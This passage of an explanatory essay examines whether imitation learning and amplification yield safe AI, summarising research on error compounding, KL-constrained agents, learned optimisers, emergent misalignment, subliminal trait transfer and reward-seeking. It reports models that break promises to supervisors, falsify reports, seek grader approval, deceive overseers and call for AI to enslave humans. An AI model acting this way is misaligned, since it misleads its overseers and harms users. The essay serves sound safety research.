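Amplification already provides some data of this kind. H works with answers from copies of A0, so the record includes H's reactions to A0's mistakes, and A1 can learn from them. But A1 will make mistakes of its own. To cover those, the developers would have to show H some of A1's half-finished answers and ask how H would continue, which would take more of H's time.

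Later work suggested that the square was not an unavoidable feature of learning from recorded demonstrations. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, examined imitators trained by log loss, where the earlier analysis had counted wrong actions. They first assumed that the expert always acts in the same way in the same situation, that the true expert is among the candidates, and that the candidates use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If R is the largest possible difference in total reward between two runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator falls short of the expert by at most

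8R ln(2N/δ) / n,

where N is the number of candidates and n is the number of complete demonstrations.

The length of the task does not appear in this formula. If there are a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, the shortfall is at most about 1.5% of R with 99% confidence, whether a demonstration has 100 steps or 10,000. When every step can earn its own reward, R grows with the length of the task, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length rather than its square.

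The proof measures error over whole runs instead of single steps. An imitator and an expert who start in the same situation remain in the same situation until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, and they can lose at most R by disagreeing. Log loss adds up over a whole demonstration, so training on it directly reduces the chance of any disagreement during the run. The earlier result is still correct, because a low error rate per step doesn't guarantee a low chance of error per run.

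Foster and colleagues found, as they expected, that longer tasks did not make the imitators relatively worse at controlling a simulated walking robot or playing an Atari game. The results for generating text were broadly similar but less clear.

But H doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues showed that this makes imitation harder. The shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations. In the worst case, when each step earns a reward, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the task's length. It grows more slowly if H's random choices make little difference to the result, such as whether to sign off with "Thanks" or "Best", than if they might matter a great deal, such as whether to examine the cooling pump.

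These results are more encouraging about the usefulness of imitators than about the risk of catastrophe. A shortfall of 1.5% could mean that the imitator is always slightly worse than H, or that it does as well as H in 98.5% of runs and causes the worst possible outcome in the rest. For this reason, Cohen and colleagues objected to judging safety by a loss with a fixed maximum. They thought it was much worse for an event's probability to rise from one in a billion to 1% than from 1% to 2%, because when people keep an event that unlikely, they usually have good reason to.

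### From one call to a million

Amplification can turn a very small error rate into a large one. If each call to a model has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful fault, and the system makes a million independent calls, the chance of at least one fault is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

How much this matters depends on what H does with a faulty answer. Suppose H always consults two helpers, and each new round of training introduces a fresh fault into one answer in a million. Let c be the chance that a helper's fault gets past H and into the final answer. If p is the fault rate in one round, the rate in the next is roughly 0.000001 + 2cp. By the twentieth model, A19, which stands in for just over a million people, the results are very different:

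| Chance that a helper's fault gets past H | Fault rate of A19 |
|---|---|
| 100% | About 65% |
| 75% | About 0.7% |
| 50% | 20 in a million |
| 25% | 2 in a million |

With two helpers, the fault rate levels off if H stops more than half of their faults. With ten helpers, H would have to stop more than nine in ten. In general, the rate levels off only if each fault causes, on average, fewer than one new fault in the next round. DAgger similarly works well only when the expert can recover from a mistake.

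H is more likely to stop some faults than others. If a helper says that a pump weighs 4,000 tonnes, H will probably notice the error. A fault that a model has designed to get past H will do so much more often, so c could be close to 100% even if H is good at catching honest mistakes. The distinction between deception and ordinary imperfection therefore matters for the whole system as well as for a single copy.

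Faults may also not be independent, since copies of one model tend to share their mistakes. The chance of at least one fault may then be lower than 63%, but a fault that does occur may affect every copy, leaving none to catch it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described another way faults could spread. Assistants at each level control those below them, and if they have even a slight desire for their own happiness, they might trade favours until the whole bureaucracy is corrupt.

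Eli took some reassurance from ordinary companies, which can do things no single employee could and usually misbehave only moderately. Their executives understand the overall plan fairly well, and a small team in one department has too little power to do much damage. An amplified system might also tolerate faults if the people near the top understood the plan and no single answer could do serious harm. But nobody in Yudkowsky's bureaucracy has an overview, so it would lack the protection of informed people at the top.

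### When a stronger agent starts from the imitation

When developers train an imitator further with reinforcement learning, they often limit the resulting agent's KL divergence from the original imitator to stop it from doing anything too strange. They reason that if H would never do something terrible, the imitator probably won't either, and neither will an agent kept close to it. Cohen and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this reasoning can fail even if the imitator is very good.

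The failure arises partly because KL divergence depends on direction. Training by log loss makes KL(H‖imitator) small, and the limit on the agent keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but KL(agent‖H) can still be large. If H never switches off the monitoring system and the imitator does so once in a million times, the divergence from H to the imitator is only 0.000001. An agent that behaves just like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from H, because it sometimes does something H never does.

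An agent can also make the rare action common. If it does something every time that the imitator would do once in a million, it diverges from the imitator by ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. A limit of 20 nats for a whole conversation would allow this. An imitator could therefore be safe enough for ordinary use, because people would almost never see its worst outputs, and still be unsafe as a restraint on an agent that searches for them.

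Cohen and colleagues argued that more training data might not remove the problem. They considered an ideal imitator that weighs every possible program as an explanation of H's behaviour and favours shorter ones. One explanation is that H behaves normally until some event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward. Nothing in H's records contradicts this, so the imitator can't rule it out. If this explanation takes 30 more bits to describe than the normal one, the imitator gives it at least 2⁻³⁰ of the normal one's weight, or about one part in a billion. An agent that waits for the event can then follow the reward-seeking plan while diverging from the imitator by about 21 nats.

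As the records grow, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complicated, and so does the plan. But Cohen and colleagues proved that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. The result doesn't depend on how trustworthy H is.

They also tested whether a real model would show a similar weakness. They used Mixtral, a language model, to write conversations between a teacher and a student, then trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned more reward when a second model scored the student's replies as more positive, and it had to stay within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral over the whole conversation.

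The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student often was too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The first few silences used up much of an agent's allowance. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence because it fit the pattern of the conversation, so staying silent used very little of the remaining allowance.

A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent was probably much further from real people than from the model that imitated them. When another language model compared the conversations, it rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the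 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

Silence is annoying rather than catastrophic, and Mixtral is a weak model by the standards of late 2026. The experiment also didn't test whether seizing control of the reward is simple enough for an imitator to treat as a real possibility. But it does support the rest of the argument, that an agent can find a simple behaviour people would hardly ever show and use a small allowance to switch to it permanently. Spreading the same allowance over a longer conversation didn't reduce the share of time the agents were silent, so Cohen and colleagues advised developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per word.

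Replacing KL divergence with another common measure, total variation distance, would make things worse. Total variation distance measures how much probability the agent moves from some actions to others, so a 1% limit would let the agent give a 1% probability to something H would never do, even if the imitator were a perfect copy. A limit on KL(agent‖imitator) would prevent that action because the divergence would be infinite. The weakness of KL appears only when the imitator is imperfect.

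As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues proposed using the imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model of H is in its collection, it never gives an action more probability than H would. An agent within 10 nats of this imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of H, and it can't do anything that H would certainly never do. They described this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

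The agent would sometimes have no acceptable action and would have to stop and ask a person. Staying close to H would also limit how far its abilities could exceed human ones, although Cohen and colleagues still expected them to be "decently-superhuman". The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to build a practical version of this imitator. Developers could train several ordinary models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but Cohen and colleagues were reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible. All the models might make the same mistake about H, and taking the lowest probability would not correct it.

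## Does a trained imitator work like the person it imitates?

Developers can't test A0 in every situation it will meet. If it reaches its answers the way H does, they can use what they know about H to guess how it will behave in situations they haven't tested. Suppose H asks about backup power in every design review because H once saw a hospital lose electricity. A0 might ask only when a design mentions pumps, because H's question usually followed a mention of pumps in past reviews. Both will ask about backup power for a waterworks, but A0 may not ask about it for a data centre if the design doesn't mention pumps.

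### What people leave out of their words

Yudkowsky expects the difference between people and their imitators to be enormous. In *AGI Ruin*, he argued that "Words only trace our real thoughts". People never write down most of what goes on in their heads, so developers can't put it in a dataset for a model to copy. H might half-consciously compare a schedule with a dozen projects that ran late, then write that the schedule looks tight. The training data would contain only that remark.

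He concluded that training a powerful system entirely on human words is hard and probably impossible, unless the system contains "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", which could fill in the missing thoughts by their own reasoning. But he thought such a system would no longer really work as an imitation of human thought. He also wrote that whatever happened inside GPT-3 was very likely so alien that it wouldn't translate into human ideas, even if people could read the network's numbers. Training doesn't straightforwardly fix this, because a loss function scores only what a model does. Nobody knows a general way to put a chosen property inside a model or to verify that it is there.

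This shows that the data doesn't determine how an imitator thinks, but it shows less about what the imitator will do. H's unwritten comparisons affect which schedules H complains about, so a model that predicts the complaints well must have learned either a similar comparison or a quite different process that gives much the same results.

### The actress and the drunk

Yudkowsky has compared a language model to an actress, who can play a character without sharing the character's aims. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that an AI that imitates a drunk person doesn't become drunk. The supplement also warns that people's reactions to kindness or moral teaching depend on how human brains work, so an AI might react differently. If A0 has only learned to copy H's past answers,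 it might not adapt to new instructions as H would.

*If AIs are trained on human data*, another supplement to the book, accepts that such training makes human concepts more prominent in an AI's thinking, but argues that this doesn't help much. It compares the situation to monkeys at typewriters, which are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet* than all of Shakespeare, but still have no realistic chance of producing even that act.

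*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is an online dialogue in which two invented characters argue over the actress. Simplicia, who is hopeful about imitation, points out that the drunkenness example doesn't carry over to every skill, because a model that predicts the answers to arithmetic problems has to do arithmetic. Doomimir, the pessimist, answers that arithmetic is only knowledge, whereas someone predicting a conversation in a bar needs to know what the drinkers know and would predict it less well if drunk. Simplicia replies that it doesn't matter whether the actress is really drunk as long as she stays in character.

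Her example is modular addition, which works like a clock face, where 8 + 7 = 3. Researchers trained small networks on some of the possible sums and then worked out how the networks solved the rest. One network had learned to place the numbers around a circle and add their angles with trigonometry, using identities such as

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

A network with a slightly different design had learned to find the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock, 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 8 and 10 all add up to 6, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the line from 3 to 9. Each of the other totals has its own line. When two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross. The network used a second circle, with the numbers in a different order, to tell such pairs apart.

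A schoolchild would add 8 and 7 and subtract 12. Neither network did this, yet both gave correct answers to sums that were not in their training data. So a model can use an unfamiliar method and still behave well in new situations.

Doomimir objects that good conduct, unlike arithmetic, has no single right answer. On messier tasks, he expects training to find functions that behave strangely on unusual inputs. He and Simplicia discuss a program that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level of a video game. When the developers moved the coin, the program still ran to the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels prevented this. Doomimir complains that people understood the fault only after seeing it, and that a powerful AI could have thousands like it. The developers of A0 could likewise add data centres to its training, but only if it occurred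 to them that A0 was responding to pumps.

Unlike a language model, the actress also had aims of her own before she took the part. A network starts as random numbers, so any aims it has must arise during training. Simplicia says that a language model isn't an agent that has a model of people, because "The model is the model." Doomimir answers that this is true only for now, and that training for more powerful thinking will produce general search methods that can serve any goal.

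### Copying a planner or planning how to copy

Yudkowsky and Christiano had discussed this transition in June 2022. In his response to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano called it fairly plausible but not at all obvious that too much human thought is hidden for imitation to produce powerful systems. He thought recent progress in language models had raised to something like 50% the chance that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI transformed the world. He also said there were many methods between copying each step of someone's reasoning and rewarding only the final result.

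Another participant took Yudkowsky to mean only that imitation wouldn't work as a safety plan. Yudkowsky agreed with this reading. He wrote that developers could definitely train powerful systems to imitate human thoughts, but in the limit they would just get a powerful learned optimiser "that figures out how to imitate them".

Christiano replied that optimisation can be either a result of imitation or a means to it. Suppose H compares five ways to fix a design and recommends the cheapest. A model might compare the same five because it has learned to reason as H does, in which case the goal of its optimisation comes from H. Or it might search through possible theories of H to predict what H will write, in which case the goal comes from somewhere else in the model. Christiano expected most real systems to be messier than either case.

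Christiano thought the language models of 2022 strongly appeared to copy human optimisation. Getting a model to solve a problem was much easier by having it write out a person's reasoning than by constructing a text whose next words it could predict only by solving the problem. He accepted that this might change, but asked whether it would change before or after models became superhuman. Yudkowsky had given little argument about the timing, and Christiano considered 50% a more reasonable starting point. Each stronger model that still copied human optimisation would be weak evidence that the change would come later.

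One reader thought the order was obvious, because superhuman behaviour requires optimisation. The reply was that a fast imitation of an ordinary person is already superhuman in some respects, and so is an imitation of a person with extra help. Amplification relies on both. Another reader found the distinction needlessly confusing, arguing that anything that imitates an optimiser is an optimiser, and preferred to ask whether the imitator's goals match the person's. That question is simpler, but it leaves out how the model acquired its goals, which affects whether they will still match the person's in new situations.

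### Kosoy's argument about simplicity

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on the mathematics of learning, assumed that an imitator learns roughly as an ideal predictor does, weighing explanations of its data and favouring simple ones, but with limited computing power. To imitate a person exactly, it usually needs a true model of that person among its hypotheses, as Cohen's imitator does. The networks of 2022 were too small to contain a model of a brain, but they were getting closer to the size required.

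Even if a network is large enough to model a brain, a predictor that favours simplicity starts out giving that model very little weight, because a brain takes a great deal of information to describe. But because brains aren't random, someone who understood evolution and the rest of the world could work out many of their features without storing them one by one. A hypothesis that contains such a reasoner could be much simpler than a full description of the brain.

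Suppose that describing H's brain takes a billion bits and describing a reasoner that can work out how H behaves takes a million. If each extra bit halves the starting weight, the reasoner's starting weight is 2 to the power of 999 million times the brain model's. H's records could reverse this advantage only if the brain model predicted them better. Krueger had worried earlier that an unrealistically good planner would be simpler than H, but H's ordinary behaviour could quickly rule out such a planner. Kosoy's reasoner is harder to rule out because it predicts ordinary behaviour correctly.

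Kosoy expected an agent with goals because of her own theory of learning, in which sufficiently sophisticated reasoning about what is true can't be fully separated from reasoning about what to do. She expected AI to become such an agent before it succeeded at any task that needs reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of brains from knowledge of the wider world. She couldn't turn this into a concrete milestone, but found it very believable that the models of the time hadn't reached that point.

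A commenter thought she had picked the wrong measure of simplicity. A learning procedure such as gradient descent is short to describe but takes a long time to run. A network has limited computation for each answer, usually far less than its training used. If the measure also penalises slow hypotheses, a learned optimiser looks much less likely.

Kosoy first took this as a proposal to penalise slow hypotheses deliberately, and doubted that it would help. Emulating a brain already takes so much computation that a learned optimiser might add little to the total. Only an extreme penalty would then favour the honest emulation, and such a penalty might stop the predictor from learning well. The commenter had actually meant that ordinary networks already favour speed. Kosoy explained that her assumption also included limits on computation. Another participant argued that training penalises complexity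 much more directly than slowness, because a network can't implement an algorithm that doesn't fit in it, but a faster algorithm has no particular advantage over others that fit.

How strict the limits are therefore matters a lot. If a hypothesis loses one bit of weight each time its running time doubles, one that runs a thousand times slower loses only about 10 bits, which is negligible compared with 999 million. If a hypothesis has to finish within a fixed number of layers, a reasoner or a simulation of H that is too slow to do so gets no weight. Models that write long private notes before answering have more computation available for either.

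The weakest part of Kosoy's argument is the step from sophisticated reasoning to agency, which depends on a theory that other participants hadn't adopted. The rest gives a good reason not to assume that more data alone will produce a faithful simulation of H.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers have since examined some of what happens inside trained models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing parts of it with a more readable approximation, whose components often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced which components contributed to an answer, then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to check whether the answer changed as expected.

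When the model added 36 and 59, it used several paths at once. One estimated the answer as somewhere near 92. Another worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic in a single step. This is close to Yudkowsky's point about words, because the model learned to write out the method in its training data but produced the answer by a different one.

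This way of adding is much less alien than he predicted, however. People can understand "roughly 92 and ends in 5", and some would add the numbers similarly. People also misdescribe their own thinking. But sums are easy to study, and the researchers' method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The result points to a risk in informed oversight, where the overseer may ask for an explanation of A1's answer. The reply could be the explanation H would have given, and it could be sensible and sound sincere without describing what A1 did. The overseer needs some way to check the explanation against A1's internal activity.

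### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. They then asked the model about other subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no harmful or hostile answers to those questions.

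The training had rewarded only imitation of the examples, which contained nothing about enslaving anyone. In one control experiment, the users in the examples asked for insecure code because they were teaching a class on computer security. The assistant's code was the same, but the model trained on these examples didn't become hostile. The effect seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

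A programmer who began to write careless or even malicious code at work would not usually start calling for the end of human freedom. The model's change makes sense, though, if training had adjusted the model's picture of the kind of character who secretly sabotages users. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) supports this explanation. An internal feature associated with morally questionable characters became more active in the misaligned models, and the researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by adjusting it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

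This effect could help or harm amplification. A model trained on consistently honest answers from H may also be honest on questions H never answered. But if a few hundred of H's answers on one narrow subject look like sabotage, the model may behave badly on other subjects too. H might even have an innocent reason for those answers that the records leave out, as the security teacher did.

### Traits that pass through numbers

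*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) raises a more direct problem for distillation. The researchers instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't made up entirely of numbers in the right format. They then trained a copy of the original model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of these lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

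The researchers got similar results with other animals and with computer code. A teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code also passed on some of its misalignment through lists of numbers, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Putting the lists in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not have this effect. Transfer generally failed when teacher and student had started from different models, so the lists probably didn't contain a message that any reader could learn to recognise.

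A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Let the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and suppose that training has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jd, where J is a matrix recording how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights move in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

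d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which can't be negative. Whatever the subject of the training data, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, and never away. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version for a teacher and student that each take one small step. Real training takes many steps, so the experiments are needed to show that the effect survives.

Developers using amplification would probably start A0, A1 and their successors from the same pretrained model, because pretraining is expensive. A1 learns from answers H has written with A0's help. If H pastes in A0's paragraphs, A1 may pick up traits of A0 that H could not have found by reading those paragraphs. The chance that such a fault gets past H is close to 100%, however careful H is. H can reduce the problem by writing the final answer in H's own words, but this protection is lost if the developers save time by having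 a model of H produce the training answers, as in the 2018 experiments.

Training each model from a different starting point should block much of this transfer, but it would be expensive. It would not remove traits that are visible in the answers, which are the ones H has a chance to notice.

### An assistant as a character

If narrow training can change a model's general character, perhaps we can best understand an assistant as a character that a language model has learned to play. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, developed this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining teaches a network to enact many different characters, because its data comes from many different people. Later training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. To predict what a training example will do to the model, developers should ask what sort of character would behave as the example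 does. This explains why training on insecure code changed the model's general character, and why it didn't when the code was requested for a security class.

They left open whether the character explains everything the model does. The network might be like an operating system, running the character without having aims of its own. Or it might be like the "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that AI researchers often draw wearing a friendly mask. In that case, the network has its own aims and plays the assistant to further them, as in the actress analogy. The character's good behaviour is reassuring only to the extent that the network resembles the operating system.

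*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for the character inside three open models by recording their internal activity while they played 275 roles. The roles differed mainly along one direction in that activity, which tracked how much they resembled the usual assistant. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant made it readier to take on other identities. Keeping the activity within its normal range roughly halved the model's harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around its safety training. The models had a similar direction before they became assistants, when it was linked to human roles such as consultant and therapist.

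This is good evidence that models build the assistant partly out of human types, and it fits Christiano's 2022 picture better than Yudkowsky's. But finding a character inside a network doesn't rule out other processes that affect its behavior. A helpful consultant also isn't the same as H, whom the developers chose for individual qualities.

Current assistants are only a partial test of the theory of imitation, because their developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o had both been trained this way before researchers examined them. A surprising trait in one of these models could come from imitation, reward or both.

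### What training by reward adds

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure one effect of reinforcement. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores it, will reward. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that tries to do what the developers want, so telling them apart requires changing what the model believes about the grader.

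Stating the grader's preference in a prompt might not work, because a capable model could disbelieve it or recognise a test. The researchers instead trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. They made two copies of each model. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and an OpenAI leadership that prefers single ones, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If both copies switch to the grader's choice, their behaviour can't be an attempt to please the leadership. An earlier design that mentioned only one party had failed because models assumed that the other parties would agree with it.

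To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measurement identified the right party in nearly every case, except that the model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues thought this model had learned its role less well than the other two.

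They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3, in a version without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership or an invented European law. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little change. If later models were just better at absorbing documents, every conflict should have been affected, so that explanation is less likely.

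In a more serious test, a model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The researchers again trained two copies, with the leadership always preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
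|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A developer who tested only the first situation would have concluded that training had made the model more trustworthy. The same difference between early and late models appeared in a task that pressured them to falsify reports for a regulator.

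In another comparison, models that outside researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests were more sensitive to the grader than the original models, though the increase varied by model. On one point of coding style, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the average shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

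The late o3 model resembles the actress because its honesty depended on who was judging it. But in the experiment, aims like hers had a different source. They grew during training that rewarded results, and Højmark and colleagues think this probably happened because attention to the grader helps with almost any task. The early model had also had some reinforcement, so the comparison shows the effect of adding more but can't show how a model trained only by imitation would behave. The invented documents may also have affected the models in ways that real information about a grader would not.

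The models sometimes wrote openly about pleasing the grader, but developers can't rely on them to do so. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, which used a monitor of the model's internal activity. The monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

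These results are most relevant to the version of amplification that trains A1 for approval, and they support Hubinger's worry about it. Imitation has an advantage here, but that doesn't answer Kosoy's worry about a reasoner inside the predictor.

### Christiano's even odds in late 2026

The advantage would matter more if developers could rely on imitation alone. In early 2023, Christiano still thought imitation worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". A commenter was baffled by this so soon after the release of ChatGPT, since RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

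They were arguing about training that makes answers more pleasing. Companies have since used far more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as programming, and Højmark and colleagues report that the leading laboratories are still increasing it greatly. As of late 2026, the strongest models all combine imitation with a great deal of this training. A 50% chance now looks too high for imitation of human thought on its own.

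Today's models seem to give more support to the broader possibility Christiano also mentioned, that of methods between copying people's reasoning and rewarding results. They learn from human text before any reinforcement begins, and they work through hard problems largely in words, as he expected. Yudkowsky's claim that human words alone can't produce a powerful system remains mostly untested, because developers found it more profitable to add rewards than to test how far imitation could go. A project that used only imitation for safety reasons would have to compete with those developers.
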